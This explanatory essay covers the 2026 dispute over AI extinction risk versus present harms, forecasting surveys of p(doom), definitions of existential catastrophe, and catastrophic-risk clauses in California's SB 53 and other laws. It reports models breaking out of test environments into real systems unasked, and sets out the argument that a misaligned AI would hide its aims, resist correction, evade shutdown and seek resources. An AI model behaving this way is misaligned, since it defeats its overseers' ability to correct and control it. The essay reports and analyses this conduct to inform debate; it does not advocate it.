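# AI doom and everyday harm: what counts as a catastrophe, which harms come first, and who decides

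## What is the dispute about?

The dispute is about which harms from artificial intelligence (AI) governments should act on first. Some people fear that machines far cleverer than any human will escape human control and kill everyone. Others point to harms that don't require such machines, including lost jobs, lower pay and the way companies use the AI systems they already sell. The two camps have argued openly since 2023, and in September 2026 the argument reached an audience far outside the field.

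On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and gave his reasons in a thread on X. He had trained models for about three years, mostly at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and only for the last four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* includes the whole thread, which is more measured than those lines suggest. Coxon complained that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but carry on because they expect a less careful rival to win if they stop. He did not call the company's safety work a sham, and he thought American companies might still agree to slow down.

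Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%, and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a system much more capable than people. He also wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low, but that he feared their successors. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) rightly stresses that the figure is a personal estimate. Nobody can measure the probability of an event that has never happened, and other serious researchers put the chance of extinction near zero. Hubinger's estimate is much better evidence of what a well-placed insider believes than of how likely extinction is.

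Coxon's thread drew 159 million views, according to Newton (2026) in *The AI safety vibe shift*. Similar resignations had drawn far fewer. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) gives 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in 2024 and about a million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. He suspects that public anger over data centres had made people more receptive, and that the post then set off what economists call an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep encountering it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience is not evidence for or against the warning.

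### The charge that it was marketing

Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, at a value that might reach $2 trillion, and many readers took the warnings for advertising. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that investors who have put hundreds of billions into AI need to believe it is the most powerful technology ever made, and that a machine able to end civilization can surely handle email. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour borrows the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Seymour also argues that the fantasy of extinction draws attention from damage AI is already doing. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, went further and called the episode a "psy op". Ough (2026) explains in *Welcome to the AI doom wars* that the remark reflects a suspicion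 that frightened voters will demand regulation so expensive that only today's leading companies can afford to comply.

Some facts make a planned campaign seem less likely. Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have owned any of his shares in the company, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), though he still owns a stake in OpenAI. Hubinger had said much the same in a 2022 talk, before Claude existed. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, traces the worries of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to a 2013 debate, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power.

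All this counts against Musk, but it hardly affects Serazio's or Seymour's arguments, because both accept that the people giving the warnings may be sincere. A sincere warning can still help to sell shares. It may also be correct, so the prediction needs to be checked regardless of who profits from it.

A different complaint seems to deserve more weight. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, and several other journalists pointed out that Coxon offered no documents and named no specific act of negligence. He reported what his colleagues believe, so anyone who wants to know whether they are right has to look at the argument for that belief.

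### Why some researchers expect to lose control

Most of the AI systems in this dispute are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from an enormous amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Developers then train them further by rewarding answers and actions that succeed. These models can converse, write software and do advanced mathematics. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI was briefing reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models.

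AI models can also take actions, through programs called agents. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport explains that in an AI agent, an ordinary computer program sends the model a goal and a description of the current situation, asks what to do next, carries out the answer, notes the result and asks again. Millions of programmers use such agents every day without alarm. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced within about a week of each other that models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems. One target was Hugging Face, another AI company. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, stressed that nobody had asked the models to do this. Newport replies that these were unusual agents, with hacking tools, few safeguards and days of unsupervised running time, and that the companies could simply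 stop building them.

Nobody died in those incidents, and the fear of extinction is about a more capable kind of AI called superintelligence, which would far exceed the best humans at nearly every mental task. Coxon and Hubinger expect it to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems research how to build better AI systems, which then do that research faster.

The argument that people would lose control of such a system owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It starts from the claim that a system can become very capable without coming to share its makers' values. Training rewards behaviour, and a system may behave well in training while still tending towards an aim its makers never intended. Almost any such aim is easier to reach if the system keeps running, keeps its aim unchanged and gains money, computing power or influence. A system able to work this out would also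 have reason to hide its aim until its makers could no longer correct it. According to the argument, it could then cause human extinction because humans stand in its way or need the same resources.

Seymour objects that an LLM has no more of an inner goal than a thermostat has. He says the argument slides from using "goal" as a label for regular behaviour to using it for a force inside the machine that can generate new goals. This is a fair objection to the more theatrical versions of the argument, in which a machine turns malevolent. It is less effective against the core argument, because a thermostat holds a room at twenty degrees without wanting anything, and the people in the room mostly care whether they can change the setting. It remains uncertain whether training will produce systems that hold to an unintended outcome so steadily, in situations nobody tested, that they resist correction.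 Marks says that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this, only methods that "nudge" models towards better behaviour. Newport doubts that LLM agents can become superintelligent at all.

### Harm without a malfunction

AI can put people out of work without escaping human control or disobeying instructions. Suppose an insurer employs forty people to assess claims and buys a system that reads claims accurately and follows every instruction. The managers find that twenty-eight people can now do the work, so they cut the other twelve jobs, either by dismissing people or by not replacing those who leave. Economists call it displacement when workers lose their jobs through no fault of their own because the work has gone elsewhere, in this case to a machine. Better alignment would not save those twelve jobs, and might make the system a more attractive replacement for the workers.

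A fix for the economic worries about AI may not address the worry about extinction, or vice versa. Americans were turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres well before extinction became a mainstream subject, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

### The quarrel since 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of language models. The paper's listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that the harms of AI are "real and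 present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" overshadowed them. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said more sharply that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

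The best-known text on the other side came two months later, on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence mentions no other harms of AI, though it does not rank extinction above them. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, tried to address this omission in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), where he listed misinformation and malicious use among the risks to grapple with now.

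Critics were not persuaded, and that August Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna replied in *Scientific American* with *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, titled *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction* in the print edition. They argued that regulation should rest on research into real harms rather than on "glorified press releases" about existential risk. In May 2026, four months before Coxon resigned, Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quoted Bender still accusing the companies of distracting the public from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

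### Four positions

People who put extinction first do so because the loss would be so large and permanent. A society can recover from even a terrible recession but not from extinction, so they think a modest probability of extinction should outrank harms that are far more likely. Most of them do not deny those other harms.

Those who put ordinary harms first want to protect the people AI is hurting today, and they argue that the companies responsible can be identified. They want rules on transparency, accountability and working conditions, where there is evidence to act on. Many also think that talk of uncontrollable machines makes corporate decisions seem inevitable.

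Others refuse to choose between present and future harms because they think both have the same cause. In their view, a few companies are building powerful systems in a hurry, with little outside oversight, and leaving other people to bear the consequences, which include job losses now and could include a loss of control over AI later. A milder view is only that present harms and uncertain future ones both need urgent attention. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group at the Institute for Advanced Study endorsed this view in 2023, according to VentureBeat.

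Finally, some regard AI as a normal technology, important in the way electricity was. They expect businesses and public bodies to adopt it slowly enough for law and engineering to manage the risks as they appear. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, sounded close to this view when he dismissed the reaction to Coxon as a "doom loop". The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that he named the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with government as ways to limit the harm.

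### Four kinds of disagreement

These positions answer several questions at once, and people often argue past each other because they are answering different ones.

Part of the trouble is that people use "doom" for different outcomes, and Coxon himself called the word "kind of silly". Hubinger's 10% was for the death of every human being. Amodei has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes that people would survive. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, wrote about permanently losing control of a superintelligence, after which "most people could die". News reports set such statements side by side as though they described the same outcome.

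The dispute is also about facts. Hubinger and Newport disagree about whether LLM agents can become superintelligent. People also disagree about how many jobs AI will eliminate and how soon displaced workers will find equally good ones. Evidence can at least partly settle these questions, but much of the evidence about extinction would come too late to be useful.

The dispute is partly about values, so agreeing on the facts would not end it. Two people could accept Hubinger's 10% estimate and the same forecast of job losses and still disagree about what to do first, because one gives great weight to generations who might never be born and the other thinks people already suffering have the strongest claim to help.

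Who should decide is a separate question. Coxon wrote that the attempt to build superintelligence was a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (workplace chat software). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to ban superintelligence outright, whereas Michael would leave much more to the companies and the market. People's views on this don't necessarily follow from their views of the danger. Newport, for example, thinks Coxon's former colleagues are wrong about what their agents can become, but he still wants Congress to consider stepping in.

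## What does "doom" mean?

A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster, and reporters collect these estimates. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives 99.99% for Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, about 20% for Elon Musk, 10% to 25% for Dario Amodei and 10% to 20% for Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton told CNN that anybody who offers such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". Better guesses would not make the list much more useful, because the people on it have not agreed on what counts as doom or by what date it would have to happen.

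### From extinction to collapse

The narrowest meaning is human extinction, in which everybody dies.

Nick Bostrom introduced a wider category, existential risk, in 2002. His 2013 definition covers any risk that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential to develop in desirable ways. If a few million survivors lived by subsistence farming forever, that would count as such a loss. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord more briefly defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent. Ord left out extinction only because humanity has no potential once everyone is dead.

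Permanent disempowerment means that people survive but lose control over their future for good. AI systems might seize power without killing anyone, or people might gradually hand it over as economies come to need them less.

Whether an event counts as a global catastrophe depends on how many people it kills. Forecasters often set the threshold at a tenth of humanity within five years, or roughly 800 million people today, while lawmakers have set far lower ones. Humanity could recover from a global catastrophe, as Europe recovered from the Black Death.

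Societal collapse is the loosest term. It suggests that governments, trade and food supplies break down, but people who use it rarely say how far or for how long. Some mean a decade of disorder, while others mean the permanent end of industrial society.

This order from narrow to wide is approximate, because the definitions measure different things. Four imaginary cases show where they differ. There is no column for collapse because that term has no agreed threshold.

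| Case | Extinction? | Existential catastrophe (Bostrom, Ord)? | Permanent disempowerment? | Global catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | Yes | Almost certainly | No, since nobody survives | Yes |
| AI systems rule for good, and most people live comfortably | No | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Someone uses AI to design a virus that kills a billion people in two years, and the world recovers | No | No | No | Yes |
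| AI takes a third of all jobs in ten years, and new work is slow to appear | No | No | No | No |

The second case causes the most trouble in arguments about AI. Some people would call it the end of any human history worth the name, and others would call it a comfortable retirement. A person's p(doom) can be several times higher if they count this case as doom.

### Why "extinction" won't do

Extinction is easy to recognise. Greaves starts from human extinction but settles on the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. The definition includes "premature" because humanity will die out eventually whatever it does, if only because the universe will run down. It extends beyond our species because the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not be a disaster from an impartial point of view if our descendants evolved into something else, or if beings that we had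 built replaced us and went on to live excellent lives. This is why the table has "almost certainly" rather than "yes".

The improved definition still leaves out outcomes that people worried about extinction fear nearly as much. One of her examples is a world government that uses advanced technology to stay in power forever while most people live in misery. Some philosophers doubt that extinction would be very bad, for instance because they think nobody is wronged by never being born. These philosophers could still dread such a dictatorship, so they also need a term that covers it.

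An obvious fix is to define an existential catastrophe as any event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. But then nobody could tell at the time whether one had happened, since a dictatorship that looks permanent might fall after twenty years. Harmless acts may also qualify. If you help a stranger across the road, the delay could change which children the stranger later has, and a century later one of their descendants could enslave the world. Greaves finds it a little strange to call helping the stranger an existential catastrophe, but she doubts the label would do much harm, because nobody could have acted on the knowledge.

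She therefore turns to expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Write E(now) for the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) for its expected value if event C were to happen, and E(X) for its expected value if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. C is an existential catastrophe if

E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(X)]

where α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

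To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose the future is worth 100 as things stand and 0 after extinction. A dictatorship then takes over the world, and there is a 1% chance that someone eventually overthrows it. The future is worth 100 again if that happens and 5 if it doesn't, so its expected value is now 1 + 4.95, or 5.95. The loss is about 94, which makes the takeover an existential catastrophe even at the stricter 90% threshold. If the comfortable retirement under AI rule is worth 40, the loss is 60, which counts as an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold but not at 90%. Two people could agree about every fact of that world, and about how good it is, and still disagree about whether an existential catastrophe had occurred because they used different thresholds.

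Expected value brings a puzzle of its own. Imagine that the dictators have secretly made their rule unbreakable and that the public finds out years later. The discovery wrecks everyone's expectations, so on a simple reading the discovery is itself the catastrophe, although it changed nothing. Greaves avoids this by counting only what an event would bring about and ignoring what it is merely evidence of. (Readers who know decision theory will recognise the dispute over Newcomb's problem.)

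Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, is equivalent to expected value, so Ord's talk of potential would not avoid this arithmetic. If potential instead meant the best future still possible, the dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow would have destroyed none of it, because that future could still happen, however unlikely it is. If it meant what humanity could expect provided it acted as well as possible, many dictatorships would also not count as catastrophes, since the worry was that humanity would not act well.

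Her argument seems right, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to conduct a survey. Whether an event is an existential catastrophe depends on how good various futures would be, and no neutral authority can settle that. Forecasters have mostly relied instead on outcomes they can count, such as deaths.

### How far the definition moves the number

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were specialists in AI, nuclear war and other dangers, and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions. They estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and the chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster put the chance of the mass deaths at 2.13% and of extinction at 0.38%, while the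 median AI expert put them at 12% and 3%.

So changing the definition from extinction to a recoverable catastrophe multiplied the experts' estimate by four and the superforecasters' by more than five. Under the same definition, the experts' estimate was between about six and eight times the superforecasters'. A news report that gives a probability without the definition omits something that matters nearly as much as who was asked. The same pattern held when participants considered all causes of disaster together. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist put catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%.

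These forecasts are now best read as history, because participants stopped revising them a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel and surveyed it again between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave a 1% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI progresses slowly, and a 5% chance if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. For 2100, the figures are 2% and 10%.

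In the same survey, the same panel put the probability of an AI disaster by 2050 at 62% or somewhere between 1% and 5%, depending on how many people have to die. The figures are not perfectly comparable, because the panel gave the larger one without assuming any particular pace of progress, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Superforecasters as a group have been sceptical about extinction, but those on the panel gave the smaller disaster a 70% chance, higher than the experts did, so they are evidently not complacent about AI.

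Other headline figures fall somewhere in between. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the result as a one-in-five chance, within five years, of AI "gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm that could kill millions". This covers much less severe outcomes than the standing panel's figure, though it sounds far gloomier. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, hundreds of times below the panel's threshold, and AI could gain dangerous weapons capabilities without anyone ever using them.

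### What AI researchers have answered

The most widely reported surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace. Its *FAQ* on methods lists surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey drew responses from 2,778 people who had presented or published work in leading AI conferences and journals. When the results appeared in January 2024, nearly all the headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized that coverage.

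The headlines made the question sound narrower than it was. AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) describes the 5% more accurately as the median for "extremely bad outcomes like human extinction". A respondent could reasonably have counted a permanent AI dictatorship with no mass deaths as such an outcome. The 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers that Alexander cites also combined extinction and a similarly severe, permanent loss of power in a single question. Both results are good evidence that worry about very bad outcomes is common among people who build AI, but neither isolates the chance that everyone dies.

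Researchers also differ widely, which a median does not show. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that roughly 40% of the AI Impacts respondents gave catastrophic outcomes a probability above 10%. Field then surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. One group regards AI as a tool that its owners can always switch off, while the other expects advanced systems to develop drives of their own, including self-preservation. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% also thought that such risks are generally overstated. The two views are compatible, but a writer could quote either one alone as expert opinion.

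The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety research, and Field infers that explaining these ideas better might change their minds. That may be true, but it's at least as likely that people who find a danger implausible don't read about it. Only a tenth of the people Field invited took part, so the survey is weak evidence about researchers in general.

The format of a question can affect people's answers even more than its content does. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to give the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked them to give the chance as "one in" some number, the median was about one in 15 million.

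### Twenty-two people and a million years

Months of discussion during the tournament had hardly moved the superforecasters and the AI experts towards each other, so in April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this second attempt as an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The researchers recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people who were concerned about AI, mostly through recommendations from the project's funder, Open Philanthropy. They chose both groups for their opinions, so the results don't show how common either opinion is.

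For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small convergence came from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public responded after GPT-4 came out.

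Rosenberg and colleagues defined "existential catastrophe" as either human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse qualified if world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, or if the human population stayed below one million. In either case, this had to begin before 2100 and last without a break for at least a million years.

No jobs crisis could meet that standard. World output in 2022 was about $100 trillion, so it would have to fall by 99% and stay that low for several times longer than our species has existed. If AI put half the world's workers out of a job, there might be misery and revolution, but the machines would still be producing things. The study's 20% and 0.12% figures therefore don't apply to arguments about unemployment.

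The tests also exclude most of what people mean by permanent disempowerment. If AI systems took over the world and ran a booming economy while five billion humans lived on with no say in anything, output and population would both be high. The study would therefore not count this as a catastrophe, though Bostrom and Ord might well do so. The researchers first wanted a definition closer to Ord's, but they could not find satisfactory criteria for deciding when humanity's potential had been destroyed, a difficulty Greaves's paper helps explain.

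Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether the two groups would agree more about a less extreme outcome by asking for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median rose about eightfold, to 1%, and the concerned group's rose to 32%. The gap between the groups shrank in relative terms but grew in percentage points.

The concerned group and the sceptics came much closer on a question about the next thousand years. Their median estimates were 40% and 30%, respectively, that at least one of these would happen: AI causes extinction, whether on purpose, by accident or through misuse; misaligned AI halves the human population; or AI pushes human well-being below four on a ten-point scale.

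The wider definition can't alone explain why the gap narrowed, because the question covered more kinds of harm than the original and also gave them another nine centuries in which to happen. There are signs that the longer period explains much of the narrowing. When participants estimated the year in which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The gap also stayed wide on the question about 60% of humanity, which kept the 2100 date. That question left out low well-being, however, so we can't tell from it exactly how much each change contributed.

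The groups also wanted different evidence. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and asked for demonstrations. Their median estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, if by 2030 a testing organisation found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The escapes from test environments that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 are this sort of evidence, though escaping a test environment is only part of that condition.

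### How the forecasters' AI predictions fared

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the 2022 predictions on the 38 tournament questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by 2025. Superforecasters and domain experts had both underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three about tests of language models, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

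An earlier exercise, in which Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023, had a similar result to the tournament. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. Machine learning researchers corrected themselves by the second year, while superforecasters kept guessing too low. Forecasters who worry about AI have done better recently. In the group described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters gave human-level AI more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes, and the group's median forecasts for five tests related to AI research were mostly accurate.

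These results don't settle whether the worried are also right about extinction, because the institute found no link in its data between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and how worried they were about the long run. Over all 38 questions, on subjects including hydrogen prices and carbon capture, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individually neither could beat a simple extrapolation of current trends.

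The misses weaken one argument for scepticism. People who thought AI would not displace humans as the main force in the world until 2450 had a reason to worry less about 2100, and progress since then has been much faster than superforecasters expected. But the sceptics never relied entirely on slow progress. In the 2023 study, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, slightly more than the concerned group gave. The sceptics doubted that such systems would want to kill everyone or be able to, and a gold medal in mathematics is little evidence against either doubt.

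### Should people stop quoting p(doom)?

Many people who take the danger seriously would like to drop the term. Suppose Alice and Bob both put p(doom) at 10%, but Alice means that AI systems will seize control of the world and Bob means that they will kill everyone. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would have about a 25% chance of causing literal extinction. If Alice and Bob both accept that guess, Alice's 10% for takeover implies 2.5% for extinction, and Bob's 10% for extinction implies at least 40% for takeover. Their estimates differ by a factor of four, although they think they agree.

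Critics also say that people adjust their figures after hearing what famous researchers say, so an average of many estimates may count a few original opinions many times. They add that giving a bare number makes the future seem like the weather, something people can't influence. Someone might say 5% because she is confident that governments will halt the most dangerous projects in time, while believing that the outlook would be terrible if they didn't. A listener who concludes from her 5% that no action is needed has taken her to mean the opposite of what she thinks.

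Defenders reply that ordinary language is no better. "I'm quite worried about AI" has no definition or date either, and someone whose p(doom) is 1% could say it as easily as someone whose p(doom) is 60%. Asking for a number makes people reveal which they mean. A p(doom) of 50% is alarming on any reasonable definition of doom, so a listener learns a good deal from hearing it. Greenblatt thinks that whether a takeover would kill a quarter of humanity or nine-tenths of it shouldn't much change what anyone does. One of the sceptics in the 2023 study similarly thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

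A rough p(doom) can distinguish people who think the danger is negligible from people who think it is considerable, which is often what a listener most wants to know. It can't support finer comparisons, such as whether Amodei is more pessimistic than Hinton, though a published list encourages them.

It takes only a few more words to state the outcome and the date. Hubinger stated both, so his estimate can be compared with the panel's. He puts the chance that every human being dies within a decade at over 10%. The median expert on the institute's panel, assuming rapid progress, puts the chance that a tenth of humanity dies by 2050 at 5%. Hubinger's figure is more than twice as high, for a far worse outcome and an earlier deadline, so he and the panel disagree by much more than the difference between the two percentages.

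## Which harms do laws and AI companies call catastrophic?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. Forecasters usually use "global catastrophe" to mean hundreds of millions of deaths. SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and was the first American law aimed at the most capable AI models. The other conditions in its definition exclude far more harms than the casualty threshold does.

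### SB 53, clause by clause

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts a risk as catastrophic only if it is "foreseeable and material", so a developer doesn't have to plan for trivial dangers or ones nobody could have predicted. The risk must also come from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A model can therefore pose a catastrophic risk under the law even if its developer has never released it.

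The developer's activity must also "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A material contribution need not be the main cause. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* instead uses the phrase "will result in", which suggests a stricter test than the statute contains.

The harm must also be one "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following":

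- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A risk qualifies only if the harm is large enough, comes from one incident, and involves something on that list. Some summaries misstate this test. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the harm and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives joined by "or". On that reading, the risk of a model escaping its user's control for a minute and hurting nobody would be catastrophic, though the statute requires that more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in lost property could foreseeably follow.

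The law makes exceptions for information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm done by a combination of programs to which the frontier model added nothing important. Under a separate clause, a fall in the value of shares is not a loss of property, so a $10 billion drop in a company's stock market value caused by its own rogue model would not count by itself.

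The label mostly leads to paperwork, but the requirements have some force. A developer with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The law itself does not set a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back.

Developers must also report any "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days. These incidents include catastrophic risks that have come true, but they can also be much smaller, such as a single death or injury that results from losing control of a frontier model, or some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

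### New York's near-copy and California's failed bill

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewritten text, in the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definition almost word for word. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, treats the two definitions as the same. New York will be stricter about incident reporting and penalties. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a repeat violation can cost them $3 million.

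Before the rewrite, New York required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. That test was stricter because a contribution can be material without making the harm probable.

The California Legislature had first tried a broader definition, "critical harm", in *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Newsom vetoed. The term covered mass casualties from weapons of the same four types. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or certain crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight. The bill set no number for mass casualties. It did not require the harm to come from a single incident, and it expressly included a "series of cyberattacks". A final catch-all covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

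SB 1047 would have required much more of developers. They would have needed the ability to shut a model down completely, a yearly outside audit, and, before releasing a model, good reason to think it posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm. After vetoing the bill, Newsom convened experts who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. A draft of SB 53 still required yearly audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The enacted version only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

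California reduced both the duties its law places on companies and the kinds of harm the law covers. With lighter duties, the law could have covered more kinds of harm, since each addition would cost companies less.

### Europe's wider term

The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without a threshold of deaths or dollars. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models, have a significant effect on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The effect can come from a model's wide use alone, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". One of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, also mentions economic security. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure.

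In practice, companies work from a narrower list. The EU's Code of Practice, which they can follow to show they comply with the Act, singles out four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy both California and the EU, covers the same four. California's list includes all of them except manipulation. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three, but describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and thinks monitoring a model after release will often work better than testing it beforehand.

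"Systemic risk" has yet another meaning in the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review commissioned by governments and chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Its first edition, in January 2025, sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and put effects on the labour market in the last group. The report has no legal force, but it shows that scientists who were not drafting a law counted job loss among the risks of AI.

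### What the companies count

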